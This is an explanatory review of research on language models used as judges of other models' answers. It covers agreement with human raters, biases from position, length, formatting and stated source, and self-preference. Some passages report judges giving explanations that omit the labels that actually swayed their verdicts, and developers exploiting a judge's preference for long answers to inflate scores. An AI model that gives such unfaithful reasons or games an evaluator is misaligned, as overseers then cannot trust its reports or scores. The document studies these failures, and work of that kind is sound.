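| Replies in conversations on set topics (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
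| Replies in everyday conversations (DailyDialog) | Rank correlation | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Replies in conversations with set personas (Persona Chat) | Rank correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| English–German translation (WMT 2020) | Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28, but individual results ranged from −0.24 to 0.84, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. A negative kappa means that the model and the raters agreed less often than they would have by chance. On DICES-990, the raters agreed poorly with each other, so GPT-4o had no firm standard to match. The Topical Chat result is more worrying for anyone evaluating dialogue systems, because people agreed fairly well about the replies but GPT-4o hardly agreed with them.

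These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Some scores are also lower because the researchers substituted random answers when models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, which sometimes happened, particularly on medical and safety questions. However, the variation in scores does not follow how hard the tasks are for people, and no model was best at everything. All the models also matched human raters better on text written by people than on machine-generated text, which is what a judge usually evaluates.

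### How agreement changes with the raters

Which people the researchers ask also matters. On the JUDGE-BENCH tasks with graded scores, all 11 models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field, but they call this speculative. The two groups also rated different datasets, so some of the difference could come from the tasks.

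MT-Bench contains a small example of the same problem. Zheng and colleagues cast some of the votes themselves. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them 92% of the time and with the other labellers 85% of the time. The 92% figure comes from only 201 comparisons. Still, people who design an evaluation may share more of the judge's standards than other raters do, and they are often the ones who check whether its verdicts look sensible.

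Medicine is a harder test because the raters are experts and mistakes matter. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, July 2026) compared five LLM judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored too leniently and GPT-5 too harshly. Combining judges into "juries" to balance out their biases improved agreement on only one more criterion. If the judges had differed from the clinicians only in strictness, combining a lenient judge with a harsh one should have helped more.

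The clinicians' ratings appear to come from an earlier study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Its six raters were senior doctors with at least three years of clinical experience. They evaluated 506 question-answer pairs, mostly in English and the rest in Kinyarwanda, and received about $9 per pair. The MT-Bench labellers earned about 50 cents per verdict, and this difference in pay may explain why studies with expert raters are rarer. The healthcare study used machine translation for some answers, so language may have added to the difficulty.

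### Judges that passed a serious test

Other judges have agreed well with medical experts. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a judge for real exchanges in which patients asked an AI system about their surgery. Physicians and the judge sorted the exchanges into the same four categories and agreed in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply a chance agreement rate of about 53%, compared with 25% if the raters had used the four categories equally often. Most exchanges must therefore have fallen into one or two categories, but the high kappa means that the judge also matched the physicians on many of the less common cases. Overall, the judge rated the AI system no more or less favourably than the physicians did.

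In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, which later appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, Croxford and colleagues (2025) had judges score AI-written summaries of patients' records. Both the judges and the human raters used a questionnaire that earlier research had validated for this purpose. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), where 1 means perfect agreement between numerical scores. The median difference between its scores and the human scores was zero, and an evaluation took 22 seconds.

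Both successes involved a narrow task and explicit criteria, which probably helped. But explicit criteria cannot be the whole explanation, since the Rwandan clinicians also worked from a fixed set. A judge seems to need retesting for each new task and group of raters, as Bavaresco and colleagues recommend. These studies show that a judge can apply a professional standard much as professionals do. They do not establish what patients prefer, and an evaluator of an ordinary chatbot usually wants to know which answer users would like better.

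### Reliability is not validity

A judge can be reliable, giving the same result every time, without being a valid measure of quality. One that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable, but its choices would not show which answer was better. Norman and colleagues had 17 judges repeat the same evaluations several times. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1. Yet its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29, among the lowest in the study, and it had the strongest bias towards one answer position.

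Agreement with people is better evidence of validity than consistency is, because it compares the judge with something outside itself. But Bavaresco and colleagues point out that people and judges may agree because they share biases. Both might prefer a fluent answer with a mistake in it, like Vicuna's answer about bond purchases. A judge might also agree with people by relying on something that merely accompanies quality, like spelling in the fluency example.

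To detect this, researchers have to change the answers and see whether the judge's verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit changes something irrelevant, and should change when an edit alters what the judge is supposed to measure. Most research on bias tests only irrelevant edits, and a judge that gives every answer the same verdict would pass those tests perfectly.

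The experiment concerned scientific claims that go further than the evidence allows. A cautious claim might be that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Some relevant edits broadened the claim, for example to all basins, and others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, the style or the order of the clauses. One language model wrote the edits, a second checked them, and three people compared each pair of sentences without knowing which was edited. The final test included 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones that at least two of the three people agreed had the intended effect.

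Seven judges gave numerical scores, and a difference in score counted as a changed verdict only if it was large enough. This cut-off was set separately for each judge so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after irrelevant edits. Without it, a judge that changed its verdict at random could look sensitive to the relevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, responding to 56.1% of the relevant edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 9.3%. All seven responded more often to edits that widened a claim than to edits that made it more certain, with averages of 38.3% and 26.2%. They responded to only 21% of the edits that removed a cautious word such as "may".

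This is strong evidence that a stable judge can miss what it is supposed to assess, but the edits concerned overstated scientific claims, not chat in general. Many users may not care whether an answer contains "may", and a judge that overlooks it could still predict their preferences. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models. The 94.5% figure may be too high because it excludes edits that lengthened sentences. The three people could not agree on whether those edits changed the meaning.

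### How much of the human vote is style?

Chen and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on the human votes in MT-Bench, using only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting, short character sequences and the number of cautious words. On questions outside its training data, it chose the same answer as the human voter in 67.4% of 2,575 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its kappa was 0.35, half the 0.70 that corresponds to GPT-4's 85% agreement when ties are excluded.

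This does not mean that half of GPT-4's agreement comes from style, because better systems tend to write differently from worse ones, and so style can predict people's votes even when they vote on content. With systems as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a predictor could do fairly well by recognising which system had written each answer. People may also like longer answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. The predictor's success also seems to depend partly on quirks of each dataset. In the two cases where the researchers could train it on one dataset and test it on another, kappa was only 0.16 and 0.11.

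The result does show that we cannot tell from an agreement rate how a judge reached its verdicts. A judge with no understanding of the answers could score 67% on these votes, so an evaluator should compare a judge's score with that figure as well as with chance. Removing the clues from a dataset is difficult. RewardBench's designers tried to keep a preference for long answers from raising judges' scores by making the better answer no longer than the worse one. As a result, Chen and colleagues found, choosing the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, another benchmark of answer pairs, instead presents every pair in three styles, and the surface predictor got only 54.7% of its pairs right.

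## Which features sway judges more than they sway people?

People often like long or neatly formatted answers. Because LLM-as-a-judge takes human preference as the standard, a judge's preference for these features counts as bias only to the extent that it is stronger than people's. Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in formatting. If a judge picks the formatted version in 80% of such pairs and people pick it in 70%, the judge's bias is 10 percentage points, even though it is 30 points away from an even split.

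Measuring how much more a feature sways judges than people requires human raters, and most studies of bias don't use them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges for 12 kinds of bias. For some, a language model changes an answer, for example by lengthening it or adding an invented book citation, and the researchers check whether the verdict changes. They consider it an advantage that this needs no human raters, because testing is cheaper and more objective. But some readers would also trust an answer more if it cited a book, and a judge that shared their preferences would also change its verdict. Most of the studies below have the same limitation. But one asks people about the same pairs as the judges, though only for formatting, and another compares judges with people indirectly, through rankings of systems.

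### Position

Position is the feature we can most easily test without comparing judges to people. Order can sway people too, but a verdict that changes when the answers swap places does not reflect a stable preference between them.

Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the order of answers sways LLM judges. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then had judges compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured the second in 5%. Claude-v1 kept its verdict in only 23.8% and favoured the first answer in 75%. These pairs were hard to judge, and even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent in 98.8% of cases. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on math and coding questions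 to 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities, so position had the most influence on open-ended questions, where human preference is the most natural standard.

Two 2026 studies appear to disagree about whether this is still a problem. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (not the 2024 paper with the same title) tests five judges with nine strategies, including a plain baseline prompt. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including the same five. The first two columns of scores below come from Soumik and the last two from Norman and colleagues.

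| Judge | Formatting, rewritten answers | Length, rewritten answers | Length, MT-Bench answers | Position, MT-Bench answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 | 0.125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 | 0.045 |

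Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, minus the share in which it prefers the other version. Zero means no preference, and 1 means the judge always prefers the version with the feature. On this scale, position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges, and Soumik concludes that it is now negligible, probably because training has improved. Norman and colleagues measure position bias as how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from 50%. They found 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which Soumik did not test.

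The conflict comes mainly from the test materials. Soumik's position test shows the judge two identical answers, and a judge that notices this can call a tie. Zheng and colleagues report that the judges they tested in 2023 also called a tie every time on identical answers, even though Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs that were similar but not identical. Soumik's test would therefore have found no position bias in 2023 either. Soumik's own results on MT-Bench, where the answers differ, show that order still matters. With one call per comparison, GPT-4o declared 14 ties in 400 comparisons. When Soumik ran both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, the number rose to 83.

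However, the exact size of the bias in the larger study is uncertain. By the study's definition of its bias score, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first answer 62.5% of the time. That rate would require at least a quarter of its verdicts to change when the answers swapped places, but the paper reports that only 12.2% did. The published score may instead be the difference between how often the judge chose the first answer and how often it chose the second, or ties may have affected it.

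Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts despite its position bias, with a reliability score of 0.988. Newer models aren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 for position bias, higher than GPT-4o, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. The 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency changed an average of 9.9% of their verdicts on MT-Bench when the order of the answers was swapped, and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4's rate in 2023 was much higher, at 35%, but that test used pairs that were harder to tell apart.

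Swapping the order of the answers, the usual remedy, discards unreliable verdicts but doesn't replace them with better ones. In Soumik's test, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the MT-Bench voters from 63.5% to 68.2%, with ties included. The other four judges gained between 0.7 and 3 points, which could be chance. Voters declared a tie in 24% of the comparisons and most judges rarely did, so part of the gain may come from calling more ties. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is always clearly better and a tie is therefore always wrong, swapping lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

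Soumik's best configuration combined swapping with a list of five criteria and an instruction to reason step by step. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the voters in 71.0% of comparisons (kappa 0.549), at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 improved most, from 58.0% to 69.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. The 71.0% has a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 76%, and it is probably partly luck because it is the highest of many results on the same 400 comparisons.

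Another option is to give the judge examples. Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They did not adopt the method, partly because a more consistent judge may not be more accurate.

### Length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer answers that are longer but no better. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. One answer about molecular biology, for instance, explained transcription and translation twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. No human raters took part, but few readers would probably prefer an answer that repeats itself.

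Ordinary long answers are a harder case. AlpacaEval's judge compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain that the designers originally left length uncontrolled because people showed biases similar to the judge's in the data they had analysed. This let developers exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that probably would not have worked on people. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50% by definition, but it fell to 22.9% when one line in the prompt told the model to be concise and rose to 64.3% when the line asked for as much detail as possible.

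The remedy is a regression that estimates how much of each verdict is due to length. It models the probability that the judge prefers system m to the opponent b on instruction x as

logistic(θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ).

Here θ represents each system's general quality, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is, where γₓ is the difficulty and ψ is how it affects each system. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from getting longer. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the middle term to zero and average the probabilities over all 805 instructions.

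For example, suppose that for one instruction the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the system's answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which raises the system's chance of winning from 40% to 55%. The researchers also keep φ from becoming too large. Otherwise, a developer could cut short the answers on which a system does badly, and the regression would attribute their poor results to their length.

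After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across all the models tested this way, the spread relative to the average win rate fell from 25% to 10%. The improvement varied widely between models. Mixtral's range shrank from 10.9 percentage points to 0.7, but an older GPT-4's shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, since a more detailed answer can be more useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that the corrected score could still be manipulated. Changing the length limits given to a model trained to obey them moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

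The correction removes the whole effect of length, including any part that people share, so it could go too far. Dubois and colleagues compared the judge's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes, and found that the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with the correction (p = 0.07). This suggests that the judge gave more credit for length than the voters did, but it doesn't show that length should get no credit.

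The two 2026 studies also reach different conclusions about length. For Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers and then expanded them without adding facts, from 64 to 178 words on average. In 16 pairs the expanded answer came out shorter, and Soumik scored these by actual length. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer versions, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter ones. With only 50 pairs, a judge with no preference could easily score 0.12 in either direction, so Claude's result may be chance. Another 25 pairs set a complete answer against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when a longer answer contained more information.

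Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. It was between 0.0004 and 0.0103 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, though they warn that they used only one prompt. But this correlation does not isolate the effect of length. If longer answers also tend to be better, an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate with length, and a correlation of zero could mean that the judge penalises it. The values are also suspiciously small, because with 2,391 comparisons, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02. The judges often gave the same verdicts, so the 21 results are not independent, but there may still be a problem with the calculation. Soumik's test is better evidence about length, though it is small.

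Neither study asked people about length, which matters because Soumik's best strategy for matching human voters also made four of the five judges more favourable to longer answers. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.28. One of the added criteria was completeness, which may have led judges to reward length. If the MT-Bench voters also rewarded length, some of this change could have brought the judges closer to the voters' preferences.

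### Formatting

Formatting is the largest bias in Soumik's study, though Zheng and colleagues did not test it in 2023. Soumik had a model write the same content twice, once as plain prose and once in markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge saw 50 pairs in both orders. Four judges strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o was almost neutral at +0.10.

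To find out whether people share this preference for markdown, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs with the formatting rendered. Soumik excluded the verdicts of a second volunteer, who chose the first response every time. The remaining two raters preferred markdown in 57% of their verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore exceeded the human rate by about 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o was slightly below it.

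Of these studies, only this one measures the excess directly, and it is a small study. One of its two raters had designed the test, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as chance. The human rate could plausibly be as high as 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would still exceed that by 27 points, but the remaining difference for Llama would be too small to mean much.

The preference also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for math and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and lists may help readers follow a technical answer, in which case part of the judge's preference is legitimate. The human test was too small to settle this, because it had only 30 pairs across five subjects.

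Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined strategy that gave the best agreement with voters helped less here, and raised Claude's bias to 0.73. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, but none of his nine strategies does this, so its benefit is unknown. Removing all formatting would also deny a system credit for a table or list that readers find useful.

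### Stated source

A judge can also react to what the prompt says about an answer's origin. An early hint came in 2023, when researchers found that Claude-v1 favoured the name "Assistant A" as well as the first position. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this directly with 100 pairs of Reddit explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They added invented labels to each pair, such as one saying that a human expert had written an answer, then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

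GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points. Both judges also preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as written by a language model, and preferred either to answers of unknown origin. On explanations, GPT-4o shifted by 18 points towards those attributed to an expert rather than an unknown source. Some other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which may be chance with 100 pairs.

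*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On stories, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points towards the newer date, and Qwen3-235B by 74 points towards an "educated" author. Gender and ethnicity labels caused only small shifts, in no consistent direction.

Neither study measured how people react to the same labels. A reader might reasonably distrust a scientific explanation from 1950, so some of the effect on factual answers could match human judgment. A date seems a weaker reason to prefer one story over another. Leaving out source information is an obvious precaution, and the MT-Bench prompt already hides the systems' names. But hiding names doesn't remove claims to authority within an answer, such as an invented citation.

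### What the explanations leave out

Zheng and colleagues named explainability as one of the two main advantages of LLM judges, because their verdicts come with reasons. In the 2025 experiment, however, no explanation from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the labels. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, even when swapping the labels had changed the verdict.

The 2026 experiment found the same for most judges, but on factual explanations Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B did so in 58%. Qwen's reasons did not reliably show what affected its verdicts. On stories, it mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons, although education shifted its verdicts there by 74 points. On factual explanations, it mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3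 points.

Both experiments asked for the verdict first and a brief reason afterwards, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. The MT-Bench prompt asks for the comparison first, and a judge that reasons before deciding might mention the labels more often. Even so, GPT-4 gave nearly the same explanation for opposite verdicts on Japanese business etiquette under that prompt. An explanation can still contain claims worth checking, such as that only one list covers dress code. But an evaluator who reads only the explanations could easily miss a bias that swapping the labels or the answers would reveal.

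## Do judges favour their own answers?

Labelling an answer with its source can change a judge's verdict, but a judge may also favour its own answers when they are unlabelled. This risk is hard to avoid because evaluators like to use the strongest chatbots as judges and often want to evaluate those same chatbots. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A strong chatbot often does write the better answer, so researchers need an independent measure of quality before they can call its preference for its own answers a bias.

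### Why a metric has a favourite answer

The theoretical reason to expect such a bias is older than LLM judges. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, examined metrics that score a translation or summary without comparing it to a human-written one. They describe a text generator as a function θ(x, y) that scores possible outputs y for an input x, plus a procedure that searches for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also turns an input and an output into a number, so it is a generator too. Its own best output is

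ŷ = argmax M(x, y), taken over all possible texts y,

and by definition no system can beat that output on the metric. Systems that write similar text will tend to score well, and a system that writes something better than ŷ will get no credit for the improvement. Metrics with a human reference differ because they depend on a text that the system doesn't have when it writes.

An LLM judge that grades single answers fits this description. But the argument shows only that the judge scores one answer highest, not that it would write that answer itself.

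For one of the three metrics in the study, Prism-src, the highest-scoring output is close to the translation its own model produces, because the score is the average log-probability that this model gives to a text. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill and just has "einen mächtigen Kater". "Kater" means both "hangover" and "cat". The human translation mentions a hangover and scores −1.6, while Prism-src's own translation says that he has "only one powerful cat" and gets a better score of −0.4.

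The other two metrics needed a rougher search. COMET-QE is a translation metric trained to predict human ratings. The researchers took candidates from an existing translation system and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. QuestEval scores a summary by checking whether questions drawn from the summary and the original document have matching answers in both texts. The researchers built summaries by repeatedly adding the document sentence that raised this score most. They compared the results with those of 10 to 20 translation systems per language pair and two sets of summarization systems, one of 16 and one of 25.

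These outputs got the top score in every comparison. From German to English, for example, the selected translations scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, 38% above the best competing system's 0.347. But the outputs were often average or worse on metrics that use a human reference. Deutsch and colleagues could not afford to have people rate the outputs, so the evidence that they were mediocre comes from other automatic scores.

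The metrics also gave human writing low scores. In German-to-English translation, Prism-src scored only one system below the human translations, and QuestEval scored nearly all the summarization systems above the human summaries. COMET-QE had less of this problem, probably because its training data included people's ratings of human translations.

Deutsch and colleagues then tested whether metrics give higher scores to systems whose output resembles the metric's own favourite. They treated each metric's favourite output as if it were a human reference and measured how closely every system's output resembled it. This similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with the systems' Prism-src scores, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. But good translations of the same sentence tend to resemble each other, so some of this correlation may reflect quality. Agrawal and colleagues had found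 in 2021 that similarity to Prism-src's own output did not cause it to rank systems higher than people did. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if that study found no sign that it distorted the rankings. They recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose problems and collecting human references to measure progress. However, references work badly for open-ended conversation.

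### Measuring self-preference against human votes

Wataoka and colleagues measured the bias in chatbots using the human vote as their standard of quality. They borrowed a measure from research on fair classifiers, where it is used to test, for instance, whether a program treats men and women equally. Here the two groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers.

One common criterion, Demographic Parity, requires a judge to choose its own answers and its rivals' equally often, even if the human labels favour one set. GPT-4 scored 0.749, which means it chose its own answer in about 87% of pairs. But the researchers note that this score doesn't account for quality and so cannot show that GPT-4 was unfair.

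Equal Opportunity takes the labels into account. It requires equal recall across the groups, where recall is the share of the cases favoured by the human label in which the judge makes the same choice. Wataoka and colleagues preferred this criterion because they took human preference as the standard. Their measure is

Bias = P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1).

The two answers in a pair are numbered 0 and 1. Y is the number of the answer people preferred, Y′ the number of the one the judge preferred, and S the number of the one the judge wrote. The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer when people preferred it, and the second is how often the judge picks the rival's answer when people preferred that one. A judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases scores 0, and the maximum is 1.

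The researchers applied this to a Chatbot Arena dataset of 33,000 conversations. Eight of the models that had written answers in the dataset also judged the answers, using the prompt from Zheng and colleagues. Each verdict came from the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the answers.

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them. They preferred the rival's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118. Its score is

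1,852/1,960 − 118/278 = 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520.

This was the highest score of the eight. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clearly positive scores. The other five were closer to zero, and three of them were negative.

### What noisy votes do to the measure

The measure treats every vote as correct. Wataoka and colleagues acknowledge that Equal Opportunity is not an ideal criterion if the labels are biased, but even random mistakes can make it unreliable when one system is much stronger than its rivals.

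A hypothetical calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is truly better in 97% of pairs, and that people vote for the better answer 90% of the time. They will then favour GPT-4 in 87.6% of pairs (0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1), as in the data. A perfect judge would always pick the better answer. When people vote for GPT-4, this judge almost always agrees, with a recall of 0.873/0.876, or 0.997. When people vote for the rival, they are usually mistaken. The rival wins the vote in 12.4% of pairs, but it both wins the vote and is truly better in only 2.7%, so the judge's recall is 0.027/0.124, or 0.218. The difference between the two recalls gives the perfect judge a bias score of 0.78, well above GPT-4's 0.52.

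The table repeats the calculation for other accuracy levels, keeping GPT-4's share of the votes at 87.6%. The last column replaces the perfect judge with a second person who has no stake in the result. This person makes mistakes as often as the first, but independently.

| Votes that are correct | Pairs in which GPT-4 is truly better | Bias score of a perfect judge | Bias score of a second voter |
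|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 91.8% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 92% | 94.8% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 97.0% | 0.78 | 0.62 |

If 92% of votes are correct, a neutral second voter has recalls of 0.92 and 0.41, close to GPT-4's 0.945 and 0.425. That accuracy is plausible because MT-Bench voters agreed with each other about as often as they would if each were right 90% of the time. The calculation is crude because it assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every pair and that each pair has a truly better answer. GPT-4 may still favour itself, but a score of 0.52 is not good evidence that it does, especially since GPT-4 chose its own answers in 89.9% of these pairs and people chose them in 87.6%.

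The same reasoning predicts negative scores for weak models. If a model's answer is better in only 3% of pairs, a perfect judge scores −0.78. The three negative scores belonged to weak open models, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. Their scores were close to zero, but these models were also poor judges, and a judge that picks at random scores zero however good its own answers are. GPT-3.5 is an exception because it scored much lower than Vicuna-13B, although the Vicuna team had rated GPT-3.5's answers higher in its own evaluation. Strength and noise therefore don't explain all the differences between judges.

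### Recognition or familiarity?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in 2024 that a judge might favour its own answers because it recognises them, even when it isn't told which they are. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, they had models judge summaries of news articles and found that models that were better at identifying their own summaries showed stronger self-preference. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference.

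Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour any text that they find predictable, whoever wrote it. They measured predictability by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i, given what comes before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own answers naturally have low perplexity for that model, and the measurements confirmed this.

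The researchers grouped the answer pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the voters each chose a given answer in each group. Most of the six models they could test preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and in four of them, including both versions of Vicuna, this preference was clearly stronger than in people. For four of the six models, the preference was about the same whether or not the pair contained the judge's own answer, which suggests that authorship made little difference once perplexity was similar. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tested on other models' answers, also reacted to perplexity more than people did.

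Noisy votes probably don't explain the small models' results, because a weak judge's verdicts should be noisier than people's, not more closely tied to perplexity. However, the study could not include GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. Familiarity therefore remains a hypothesis for the closed models.

### Earned and unearned self-preference

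Questions with checkable answers avoid the problem of noisy votes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of a fixed set of seven opponent models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions about facts) and MBPP+ (programming tasks).

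Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but usually when those answers were correct. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, and Llama 3.3 70B was right 95% of the time. On the other two benchmarks, the figures for these models were between 81% and 89%.

But when Qwen2.5 72B had the wrong answer to a math problem and its opponent had the right one, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, it did so 73% of the time. A strong model can be right in most of the cases where it chooses its own answer and still choose most of its wrong answers, because it is seldom wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, a judge might have the correct answer in 90 and choose its own every time, then also choose its own in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. It would be right in 90 of the 98 cases where it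 chose itself (92%), but it would also have chosen 80% of its wrong answers.

Even a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may not be favouring itself. It probably finds the question hard, so it might also accept another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the opponent's correct answer. Only the difference in how strongly the judge preferred each wrong answer to the correct one could be due to authorship.

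On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65.4% chance of being better than the correct ones, compared with 42.1% for other models' wrong answers. Most of its apparent self-preference would therefore have occurred even if another model had written the answers, but a gap of 23.3 percentage points remained. On MATH500, Llama rated its own wrong answers slightly lower than other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 72B, the gap was about 20 points on both benchmarks, although the MATH500 result comes from only 20 questions because the model made so few mistakes.

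The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 37,448 pairs, and attributed an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries from the 2024 recognition study, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones, by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on another. This undermines that study's evidence that GPT-4 unfairly favours itself, though GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were inferior.

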